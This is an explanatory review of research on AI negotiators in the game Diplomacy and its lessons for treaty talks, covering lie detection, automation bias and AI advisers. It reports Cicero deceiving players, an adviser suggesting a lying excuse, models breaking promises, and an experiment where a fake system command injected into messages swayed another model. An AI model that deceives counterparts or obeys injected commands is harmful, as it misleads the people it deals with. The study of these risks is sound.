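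Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the game transcripts and disagreed. In their most serious example, Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone moved into the North Sea. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. A change of mind cannot explain this, because Cicero made the promise to England after it made the plan with Germany. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to set up a demilitarised zone and soon after suggested to Germany that they attack England. Cicero finished first, with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

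In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take easy gains in Turkey and then turn on Austria. In a separate case, a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

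Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They chose a definition that does not require a system to have beliefs or intentions so that they could base their argument on its behaviour. The North Sea promise fits the definition well, since a false belief left England exposed and helped Cicero towards victory.

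The girlfriend story is a weaker case. Park and colleagues suggest that it may have won trust by making Cicero seem human. A more mundane explanation comes from Brown and colleagues, who say the language model tended to invent details about its personal life because people chat about such things during games. The developers blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to reduce this, including "timezone" and "internet", but the filter evidently missed the girlfriend story. The other player still received a false answer, and a delegation whose assistant invented an excuse for a late reply would have a problem whatever the cause.

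The transcripts show that Meta's precautions did not prevent deception, but we cannot tell from them how common it was, because Park and colleagues selected striking exchanges and did not count the promises that Cicero kept.

### Twenty-four games with the AI announced

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues recruited players from Diplomacy forums and ran 24 games, each with two to four humans and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Across all the games, humans held 69 seats and Cicero 99. The human players knew from the start that AI was taking part. Each turn allowed ten minutes for negotiation, and before it began the humans entered the moves they planned to make. They marked whether each message they sent was a lie and whether they thought each message they received was one. The games produced 27,665 messages, 20,270 of them from Cicero.

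The researchers defined two events that software could look for. Take a move $a$ that player $i$ has promised to player $j$, and let $A^i_{\text{final}}$ be the orders that $i$ finally submits. Then

$$BC(a, A^i_{\text{final}}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \notin A^i_{\text{final}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A value of 1 means a player broke a commitment. Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as a commitment. The formula doesn't account for motive, so a player who meant to keep a commitment but later changed their mind gets the same value as one who lied.

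For persuasion, $a$ is a move that $i$ suggests to $j$, and $A^j_{\text{intent}}$ is the set of orders that $j$ had planned before the talks:

$$Per(A^j_{\text{intent}}, a, A^j_{\text{final}}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \in A^j_{\text{final}} \text{ and } a \notin A^j_{\text{intent}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the researchers' example, Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and plans to move it to the North Sea. England suggests Sweden instead and offers support. Germany agrees, so the move $a$ is Skagerrak to Sweden. If Germany's final orders send the fleet to Sweden, $a$ is in the final orders but was not in the original plan, so $Per = 1$ and $BC = 0$. If Germany instead attacks England in Norway, $a$ is missing from the final orders, so $BC = 1$ and $Per = 0$. If Germany had already planned to move to Sweden and did so, both values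 would be 0.

Persuasion in this sense can include coincidence. Germany might have switched to Sweden because Russia left it undefended, and the switch would still count as persuasion by England.

| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages the recipient marked as lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 53 of 6,960 messages (0.76%) | 10.9% | 14.4% |
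| Human to human | 35 of 2,276 (1.5%) | 21.1% | 7.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 63 of 5,151 (1.2%) | 8.6% | Not measured |
| Cicero to Cicero | 77 of 13,319 (0.6%) | 7.0% | Not measured |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. That figure slightly overstates its skill, because it held 59% of the seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat were equally likely to win. Supply centre counts are better evidence of skill. Cicero finished with more of them on average than the human players in all seven roles, by 7.9 to 1.0 as Austria but only 4.1 to 3.9 as Italy.

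Cicero was much less persuasive than human players. Both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but when the recipient was human, Cicero's attempts worked only about half as often as people's did.

The figures for broken commitments need more caution because the software used to detect them made many mistakes. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained it on 8,878 annotated utterances to find promised moves in ordinary English. In one case, Italy agreed to a move on the condition that its unit was forced out of Serbia, and the software recorded a promise to move to Serbia. When experts checked 4,792 messages, the software had flagged 39, of which 20 were real broken commitments, and had missed another 8. This gives a precision of 0.51 (20/39) and a recall of 0.71 (20/28), so about half of the flags were wrong. If the software misreads people's terse messages more often than Cicero's, part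 of the gap between 0.76% and 1.5% could be measurement error.

The gap also depends on counting by message. Cicero wrote about 205 messages per seat and the humans about 107, so the same number of broken promises gives Cicero a lower rate per message. Counted per seat, the rates are nearly equal, at about 1.3 detected broken commitments per game for each Cicero and 1.4 for each human.

### Why people distrusted it

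Players perceived Cicero's messages as lies twice as often as they did messages from other humans, although the detector found fewer broken promises in Cicero's messages. The players were poor judges of lies in general. Of the messages between humans, recipients marked 162 as lies, but the senders had marked only five of those as lies. Senders admitted to 45 lies to other humans, so recipients missed nearly nine in ten.

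Suspicion of the machine probably explains part of the difference. Players guessed which opponents were AI, and the F-score of their guesses, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. In 2022, when nobody had been warned about an AI, Cicero passed as human. Players also admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of those to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues think players lied to Cicero more because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

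Cicero's writing may also have contributed. Its messages were transactional, and the filters missed some contradictions. In one of Meta's test games, it suggested that Italy move to Venice and later objected to the move. Of the 42 survey responses after the 2024 games, 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the AI players. The study's results do not separate the effect of knowing that an AI was present from the effect of what the AI wrote. A delegation that uses an assistant to draft its messages could face both problems, and the other side may be less likely to believe its true statements if they recognise the machine's style.

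### Whether the talking mattered

Cicero's victories do not show that it negotiated well, because good planning alone could have produced them. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this in 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages while four were silent. In a third of the games, the three wrote normally. In another third, only their messages about moves got through, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games. The copies did best when restricted to messages about moves, but this added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), whereas playing France rather than Russia added 2.8.

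When copies of Cicero played each other, removing meaningful language barely changed the result. Human players would probably react more strongly to an ally who sent random sentences. The researchers planned a version of the test with people, but the paper reports no results from one.

Meta's simulations are harder to interpret. Against six agents that imitated human play, Cicero's score fell from 32.0% to 13.7% when it sent no messages. But these opponents responded mainly to the number of messages. A version that sent about four times as many scored 50.4%, and removing both the intents and the filters did not hurt performance. Against six normal copies of Cicero, a version that neither sent nor considered messages scored 10.5%, somewhat below the 14.3% that each of seven equal players would average.

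Records from the human league suggest that talking to other players helped Cicero modestly. Brown and colleagues compared Cicero's final orders with those it would have given before any conversation that turn. Talking raised the number of coordinated support moves, in which one player backed a move that another actually made, from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game, compared with 3.5 for human players.

### How both accounts can be true

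Park and colleagues and Wongkamjan and colleagues studied different kinds of promise. The worst cases in the transcripts involve a conditional offer of defence, a demilitarised zone and a non-aggression agreement. The 2024 detector compares a specific move with the orders for the same turn, and uses no message earlier than the previous one. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe a conversation in which it fails, where Germany agrees to keep its border with France clear and then moves in. They also note that people often tell lies about alliances that the detector cannot identify. Cicero could therefore keep most of its promises about the next move and still betray an ally over several turns. Human players could do the same, so the low rate does not show that Cicero was the more loyal ally.

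Cicero's design helps to explain the pattern. Its messages about the current turn started from a real plan, which favoured honesty about the next move. A promise about what would happen if someone invaded had much less planning behind it, because the planner worked out moves only for the current turn and a model that imitated people filled in the later ones. The planner also gave little weight to promises Cicero had already made. Lewis's statement that the messages matched what Cicero "currently" planned describes fairly well what the design was meant to do, but an ally needs to know what Cicero will do when the orders are due.

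A negotiating assistant should therefore keep a record of commitments that the model cannot change without notice. The record would list each promise to the other side, its conditions and the official who approved it, and software would check every new draft or planned step against the record. The formula for a broken commitment is a simple version of this check. Because the formula's precision is 0.51, such a check should alert a person and leave the decision to them. It would also miss vague promises unless someone recorded them in a form the software could compare.

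### What the game leaves out

Diplomacy has 34 supply centres, and one player's gain is always a loss for the others. Two players can cooperate against a third, but all seven cannot improve their positions together. Treaty negotiators can often reach agreements that benefit every party, as the two states in the fisheries example could by adding a port to the talks. Winning at Diplomacy does not show that a system can find such agreements.

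Diplomacy players know what everyone wants and can see every unit on the board, whereas a treaty delegation has to estimate the other side's reservation point, and its own government may not have settled its priorities. After each turn, anyone can check whether a fleet went to Sweden, but lawyers may be arguing years later about whether a state respected a "rightful allocation" of water. Unlike delegations, players have no mandate from a government and don't need a parliament to ratify the result.

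The biggest difference may be in the consequences of breaking an agreement. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) at Google's DeepMind studied this with agents that played Diplomacy and exchanged formal contracts instead of sentences. When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. When the researchers made the contracts non-binding, agents that broke them won almost three times as often as those that always complied.

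Simple cheats lost that advantage when most agents punished anyone who broke a contract, and they won less often than agents that kept their word. An agent that optimised its behaviour against such a group learned to cheat very rarely, although it kept a slight advantage, and punishing cheats hurt the punishers' own results. How honest this kind of system was therefore depended on the consequences of cheating. Cicero played anonymous games that ended in 1908, so a player betrayed on the last turn had no chance to respond. States, however, continue to deal with each other, and a party to a treaty can suspend its own obligations after a serious breach. Cicero's rate of broken promises therefore cannot be used to forecast behaviour in treaty talks, where a broken promise can also do far more harm to a government than it does to a player in a game.

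## An AI adviser beside a human player

Cicero played for itself, so experiments that leave a human player in charge more closely resemble a diplomat working with an assistant. Researchers have since turned Cicero into an adviser for human players, and have used part of it to build a detector that could warn players of probable lies.

### Cicero's moves and messages as advice

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) introduces PHOLUS, an adviser that computed the moves and messages Cicero would choose in a player's position and showed them to the player as suggestions. PHOLUS recalculated its advice whenever the player sent a message.

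Forty-one people took part in twelve games of Diplomacy, with two to five humans in each. The veterans came from online Diplomacy sites and tournaments, and the novices were board game enthusiasts who had never played Diplomacy. Every turn, the software randomly assigned each player one of four conditions: no advice, message advice, move advice or both. This design keeps differences in skill from distorting the comparison. But a player who saw a good plan on one turn could still use it on the next, even without advice, so the measured differences between conditions may be too small.

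| Players | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 suggestions | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

These rates understate the adviser's influence because players often reworded its messages. When PHOLUS suggested "bounce in Galicia again?", one player wrote the same question as a full sentence. Veterans said the advice often matched moves they already had in mind.

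Gu and colleagues measured the effect on results with a regression on the supply centres that players gained or lost each turn, controlling for country, experience and the stage of the game. Having no advice had a coefficient of about −0.05, equivalent to losing one centre over 20 turns. Results were slightly better with move advice, best with both move and message advice, and slightly worse with message advice alone. Gu and colleagues do not explain the last result, but Cicero planned much better than it persuaded, so players who saw only its messages were getting the weaker part of the system. Many diplomats use chatbots this way, to draft text without any analysis of the position behind it.

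Novices gained the most. They finished with more centres than they started with in four of the five games where they received both kinds of advice, although beginners usually lose ground against experienced players. Cicero still won eight of the twelve games outright against people who could see its suggestions.

Veterans may have had a sensible reason to ignore advice that would have helped them on average. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes an expert's comments on Diplodocus, another Meta system, which played Diplomacy without messages. To attack elsewhere, Diplodocus often abandoned areas that people would defend. The expert suspected that copying this would improve his average, but he hated the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. A negotiator has even more reason to hesitate, since a government negotiates a particular treaty once and cannot make up for a bad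 result over many later games.

### When the adviser has a different goal

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the advice may have served Cicero's intentions better than the player's. If a player wanted an alliance with a neighbour, PHOLUS could still recommend moves the neighbour would see as hostile. It searched for moves that would raise the player's expected score, and players could not give it a broader goal such as "ally with Germany and deal with Austria first".

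In one game, a player controlling Italy captured Warsaw from Russia, and Russia asked why. PHOLUS suggested deflecting the question with replies such as "I thought you were lying". The player ignored the suggestion, asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw and held the city. A delegation that sent such an excuse to another government could damage its credibility for years, a harm that Cicero's scoring did not include.

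An assistant's goal can differ from a ministry's mandate in the same way. Suppose the coastal state in the fisheries talks shares its fish stock with a neighbour and has a mandate to keep a common front with that neighbour. An assistant set up to maximise licence income might recommend undercutting the neighbour's price. Following this advice would raise income but break the mandate, and a junior official who had not seen the full instructions might not notice.

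A general-purpose language model has no score for fisheries talks, but its training still gives it some idea of what a good deal looks like. Including the mandate in its input helps, if the mandate is clear and the system can hold it securely. Before the talks, a ministry can also test the assistant on cases where the instructions require a worse price than the delegation could get. If the assistant keeps recommending the better price, the delegation knows not to rely on it for that kind of choice.

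### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

Leaving the decision to a person can also waste good advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player put a different private value on each colour, so a trade could benefit both sides. Depending on the game, players could use an adviser that proposed an offer, a coach that commented on the player's own draft, or a delegate that acted for the player. All three used the same model.

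When asked which they would use again, 44% of players chose the adviser and 19% chose the delegate. But groups with access to the adviser did no better than earlier groups without AI. Groups with the delegate gained about 8% more of the maximum possible surplus, although this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, usually to something more cautious. With the coach, players kept their original decision to accept or reject an offer 96% of the time. Asking officials to form their own view before they see the AI's advice should protect their independence, but these results suggest they may then make little use of the advice.

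The game gave players only 60 seconds a turn, and the model took more than ten seconds to answer. Zhu and colleagues also note that the even swaps people preferred can show fairness and build trust, which the game did not reward. A diplomat who softens an assistant's proposal may have good reasons that a score would not reflect.

Medicine provides better evidence on how professionals respond to wrong advice. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases each. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others,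 an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The comparison group had error-free advice, so the trial does not show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. The 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that a simulated study of 223 health professionals did make that comparison and found that wrong advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level.

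*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that military cadets were less likely than civilians to follow an AI's wrong advice. The experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%. Training may explain the gap, but the cadets were also better at the task in practice rounds, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier.

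Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust. Judging by the number of trials, it seems to include cases where the participant's first answer already agreed with the AI, so there was nothing to change.

The setting of a study seems to affect how much automation bias it finds. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real jobs. This is mildly encouraging for diplomats, who know their subject and are accountable for the result. But a guess about another government's reservation point is harder to check than a doctor's diagnosis, and *Cognitive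 reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify.

### Whether skills fade

A negotiator who relies on an assistant for years may become worse at working without one. The evidence so far comes mostly from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill. In that study, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before the centres began using AI and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, and changes in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

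*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI, but they kept no clear benefit after it was removed, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

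Neither result transfers easily to diplomacy. Spotting a growth is a visual skill that doctors practise several times a day, while a junior diplomat learns to judge a counterpart over years, partly by reading the long documents that an assistant would now summarise. The Norwegian result on inexperienced doctors is more relevant, since it suggests that good performance with an assistant does not show that a trainee has learned the work. A ministry could check whether trainees have learned it by having them prepare for some negotiations without the assistant.

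### Offers that look too good to be true

Cicero's value function, which estimates each player's future score, can also help a person judge someone else's offer. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to build a lie detector called CTRL-D. Software first converts a message into a list of the moves the sender promises and requests. The value function then scores what would happen if each side did or did not follow the proposal.

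Call the recipient $i$ and the sender $j$. The proposal asks for the action $\hat{a}_i$ and promises $\hat{a}_j$, while $a_i$ is what the recipient would otherwise do and $a_j$ is what the sender might do instead of keeping the promise. With $u_i$ and $u_j$ for their expected scores, the three measures are

$$\text{Bait} = u_i(\hat{a}_i, \hat{a}_j) - u_i(a_i, \hat{a}_j)$$

$$\text{Switch} = u_i(\hat{a}_i, \hat{a}_j) - u_i(\hat{a}_i, a_j)$$

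$$\text{Edge} = u_j(\hat{a}_i, a_j) - u_j(a_i, a_j)$$

Bait is what the recipient would gain by agreeing if the sender were honest. Switch is what the recipient would lose if the sender then broke the promise. Edge is how much more a dishonest sender would get if the recipient fell for the offer.

Suppose Austria asks Italy to send an army against Turkey and promises to join the attack, but could invade Italy instead. The table gives expected shares of the final points, using invented numbers.

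| | Austria keeps its promise | Austria invades Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Italy agrees | Italy 0.22, Austria 0.18 | Italy 0.10, Austria 0.24 |
| Italy follows its own plan | Italy 0.17, Austria 0.15 | Italy 0.16, Austria 0.13 |

Bait is 0.22 − 0.17 = 0.05, switch is 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12, and edge is 0.24 − 0.13 = 0.11. The offer is attractive, but Italy would lose more from a betrayal than it would gain from an honest deal. If Austria's armies were too far away to invade, switch and edge would both be close to zero, so Italy could accept with little risk.

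High values show that Austria has an opportunity to lie, not that it is lying, so CTRL-D passes the three numbers and a numerical representation of the message's wording to a small neural network. The researchers trained this network on messages from games in which players had marked their own lies, then tested it on 1,000 other messages, 80 of which were lies.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
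|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 | 0.380 |
| CTRL-D with promises corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 | 0.457 |
| Earlier neural network using text and the balance of power | 0.263 | 0.171 | 0.207 |
| Language model asked whether the message is deceptive | 0.095 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Language model comparing promises with predicted moves | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.090 |

Precision is the share of flags that were right, recall is the share of lies that the method caught, and F1 combines the two. CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 were lies. The one false alarm was a message from Germany, which could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. With so few flags, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 75%. CTRL-D also missed 61 of the 80 lies, although Wongkamjan and colleagues had set out to maximise recall. In 41 of those 61 messages, the software found no specific moves to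 evaluate.

The language model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 45.5% of all messages when asked directly, including 412 truthful ones. The researchers had shown it the moves that Cicero expected the sender to make, and it tended to treat any difference between those moves and the message as a sign of lying. But a Diplomacy player usually has several reasonable moves, and choosing one that Cicero did not predict is not deceptive. The model's precision was 0.095, barely better than the 0.08 expected from flagging messages at random. The model is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the test does not show how a current model would do.

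On a larger set of games from Meta, CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers judged 72.7% of the flags correct. Nobody had marked all the lies in those games, so the researchers could not measure recall.

### Warnings that slow a decision

Wongkamjan and colleagues want such flags to create "friction", a pause in which a player questions a suspicious offer before acting on it. They have not tested the flags with people during a game, so it is unknown whether players would heed them or do better because of them.

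CTRL-D's high precision gives a user good reason to take its warnings seriously. Its recall is low, however, so the absence of a warning is almost no evidence that a message is honest. In the test, 8% of all messages were lies, and so were 6.2% of the messages that CTRL-D did not flag. A negotiator who trusted every unflagged message would be scarcely safer than one without a detector. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a similar problem among clinicians. When an AI withheld its uncertain predictions, automation bias did less harm overall, but the clinicians missed more cases. A treaty assistant should therefore label an unflagged offer "not assessed" unless it has checked the promises in it.

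The pause also has to make checking easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If a warning contains only the words "possible deception", the negotiator has to do all the checking. A more useful warning would show the promise in question, the loss if the other side breaks it, and any earlier statement that conflicts with it. A long explanation may not help, since explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more.

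### Without a value function

Meta trained a value function for Diplomacy by having the game played many times. Nobody can replay a fisheries treaty negotiation this way, and there is no agreed way to score the result. A detector for treaty talks would have to work without a value function's estimates or find a substitute for them.

An AI adviser could try to detect lies from wording alone, but research on written lies gives little hope for this. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 detection models and found an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements were lies. Large language models did no better than older methods. Lies are usually much rarer than that, which makes a detector's warnings less reliable. If 50 of 1,000 statements are lies and a detector is right 74% of the time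 about both lies and truths, it would catch 37 lies and wrongly flag 247 true statements. Only 13% of its warnings would be correct, so a delegation that acted on them would mostly be accusing honest counterparts.

*PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) did somewhat better on Diplomacy messages without a value function, by adding simple facts such as the players' scores to the text. Its detector reached a macro F1 of 0.60, which averages the results for lies and truths and so is not comparable with CTRL-D's 0.380, which covers lies only. Calculated the same way, CTRL-D's result is about 0.67, though on a different test sample. Even the simpler detector needed messages that players had labelled as lies, and ministries have no such collection.

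Part of CTRL-D could still be useful, because a delegation can estimate its own side of the calculation. Suppose the fishing state offers to build a port in return for a licence of 70,000 tonnes. The coastal state's officials score each outcome against having no agreement, again with invented numbers: +4 for the 50,000-tonne deal they had planned, +7 for 70,000 tonnes with the port, and −5 for 70,000 tonnes if the port is never built. By analogy with the formulas, bait is 7 − 4 = 3 and switch is 7 − (−5) = 12. Calculating edge would require the fishing state's valuation, which the coastal state can only guess.

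These numbers show that the coastal state would lose four times as much from a broken promise as it would gain from a kept one, but officials cannot use them to tell whether the fishing state is lying. A language model could help by listing the promises in a draft and prompting officials to score what happens if each one fails, although it would be less reliable where the wording is deliberately vague. The coastal state could then ask to release the extra tonnage in stages as the port is built, which would protect it even if the offer is sincere and the money later runs out.

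## General-purpose models as negotiators and as targets of manipulation

Cicero, and the adviser and lie detector that researchers derived from it, relied on components that Meta had trained for Diplomacy. By 2025, general-purpose language models could play the full-press version of the game from a written description of the board, with no special training. A ministry's assistant is likely to be a model of this kind, with some instructions and documents added. But the ministry's instructions and the other side's messages both reach the model as text, so the other side can try to give it instructions too.

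### Turning the board into text

For *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness, software that connects a language model to the game Diplomacy. For each territory, the harness writes out who holds it, which units are there, what borders it, and the shortest routes to the nearest foreign units and unconquered supply centres. A player in Venice, for example, reads that an Austrian fleet is one step away in Trieste. The harness also lists the legal moves, so models give fewer unusable orders.

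Before each set of moves, the models exchange private or public messages. Each model then writes itself a summary of what the players agreed to, whether it intends to comply, and how it rates every other player, from enemy to ally. The model is told that it will not see the full conversation when it writes its orders. It may therefore forget a promise that it leaves out of the summary. An assistant that works from its own notes of earlier treaty sessions has the same weakness.

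To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Play stopped at the end of 1925. The score was

$$\text{Score} = Y_{\text{alive}} + SC + \mathbf{1}_{\text{winner}}\,(Y_{\text{max}} - Y_{\text{win}})$$

Here $Y_{\text{alive}}$ is the last year France survived, $SC$ is its number of supply centres, and the final term rewards an early win. The published scores imply that years count from 1900. France therefore gets 25 + 16 = 41 if it survives to 1925 with 16 centres, and 25 + 18 + 5 = 48 if it wins in 1920 with 18 centres.

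OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 points, the Chinese model Kimi-K2 40.6 and the much smaller Mistral-Small 31.1. Survival alone is worth 25 points, so the difference in territory is larger than it looks from the scores. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

### Staying on good terms while expanding

Players tend to lose friends as their armies grow. Duffy and colleagues measured this by converting the other players' ratings to numbers, from −2 for an enemy to 2 for an ally, and comparing models with armies of the same size. Of the two top scorers, o3 kept positive relationships even with a large army, while Kimi-K2 was much less popular.

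The researchers suspected that hesitating to take territory from allies lowered o3's score. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages and by 0.65 points in games with them. This fits their explanation, but Kimi-K2 may instead have gained from being able to make threats. With 20 games per model, the smaller gap could easily be chance, and the study does not report a test of whether the two gaps differ. Even if the models scored equally, a government might prefer o3's way of playing, because the government has to deal with the same neighbours after the treaty.

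Two games show how much Kimi-K2's conduct could vary with its opponent. As France, it demanded concessions from an Italy played by Devstral-Small, got all of them and invaded anyway. As Turkey, facing a Russia played by o3, it gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire although it could have defended itself, and Russia later eliminated it. Duffy and colleagues chose these games as illustrations, so the games do not show how often Kimi-K2 behaves in these ways.

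The study also counted broken promises, in eight games for each of four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. These rates aren't directly comparable with Cicero's, which was a share of all messages. The newer count also treats suggestions such as "let's" as possible promises. All four models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay out of a conflict. Some of the broken support promises may have been mistakes, because support requires a correctly written order. GPT-4o did the judging, and the researchers checked it only against other runs of GPT-4o.

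### Six ways to win over an enemy

In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which all six other players rated Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one negotiation phase to improve those ratings, using a method the researchers prescribed: reasoned argument, sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a fake system command. They ran 20 trials of each method and repeated the experiment with several models as Turkey. Mistral-Small played every other country.

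In the last method, Turkey's model received a phrase that made its message look like a mandatory order from an administrator. Mistral-Small had no instructions either to obey or to resist such messages.

Duffy and colleagues counted a success whenever a player stopped rating Turkey as an enemy. Lies and apologies worked much better than reason, empathy or fairness, which had little effect. Fake commands succeeded about as often as the best of the other methods, but they shifted the ratings more than twice as far. The researchers give figures of 31% for fake commands and 11% for lies. If both are success rates, apologies must have been the most successful of the other methods.

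Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive. GPT-4.1-mini achieved significant shifts only with the fake command, which suggests that this kind of attack takes little negotiating skill.

Mistral-Small was a small model even in 2025, and a current one may be harder to fool. The experiment also measured ratings rather than moves, and a player that raises its rating of Turkey to neutral can still attack it. But a delegation might well ask an assistant for a similar judgment, such as whether the other government has become more cooperative. An assistant that reacted as Mistral-Small did could report a change of attitude because of an apology that came with no concession.

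### What good negotiators write

Human players use a wider mix of methods. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in some 4,000 games between people: discussing moves, sharing information about third parties, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, giving personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year of the game. The strongest correlations were for discussing moves (0.24) and building rapport (0.20). Both are weak, and the results may partly reflect how active a player was, since players who wrote more used more of every tactic.

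Li and colleagues then took 1,000 negotiation phases from these games and asked three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to reply to the last message in each. All three fell short of people in giving personal thoughts and reassurance. Further training on 18,420 messages from successful human play brought their style closer to that of people. Cicero persuaded human players only about half as often as other people did, so a more human style might help a model. However, Li and colleagues did not test whether the retrained models won more often.

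### Messages that bind nobody

Much of diplomacy consists of statements of intent that no one can enforce, which game theorists call cheap talk. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested whether cheap talk makes agents more consistent, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four simple games. In one game, the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose A or B. Each gets 3 points if both choose A and 1 point if both choose B. If they differ, the one that chose B gets 5 points and the other gets nothing.

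Each pair played ten rounds, and in half of the 19,200 pairings the agents exchanged one sentence before every round. The researchers measured how often an agent changed its action:

$$S = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{t=2}^{10} \mathbf{1}\{a_t \neq a_{t-1}\}$$

An agent's switching rate is 100% if it alternates between A and B throughout and 0% if it never changes. Messages reduced the average rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. Most of the reduction came from two models that had switched in nearly every round without messages. For the other two, the rate fell by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points.

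The study compared 96 combinations of model, game and setting. Messages made behaviour significantly steadier in 71 of them and less steady in five. In all five, the game was described as a social or team situation. In the international relations setting, behaviour became steadier in 13 of 16 combinations and less steady in none. The agents also chose A more often and earned more points, so they were not just repeating poor choices.

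Two delegations that use agents for routine exchanges, such as scheduling or comparing drafts, could therefore benefit from having the agents announce their next step. It is unclear whether larger models would show the same effect. A dishonest counterpart can also send these unenforceable messages, and could mislead agents that respond strongly to them.

### A contest between 253 sets of instructions

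In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues tested how much a negotiating agent's instructions matter. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for an agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated against every other agent, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. One of the three exercises was the sale of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the other two, between a landlord and tenant and between a recruiter and job candidate, both sides could gain by trading concessions across issues.

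Vaccaro and colleagues had another model rate each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often, which earned them more points overall in the two exercises with several issues, but they got less from the deals they made than colder agents did. Dominant agents took a larger share of their deals but created less total value for the two sides. A government with a poor alternative to a treaty would probably want a warmer agent than a government with a good alternative would.

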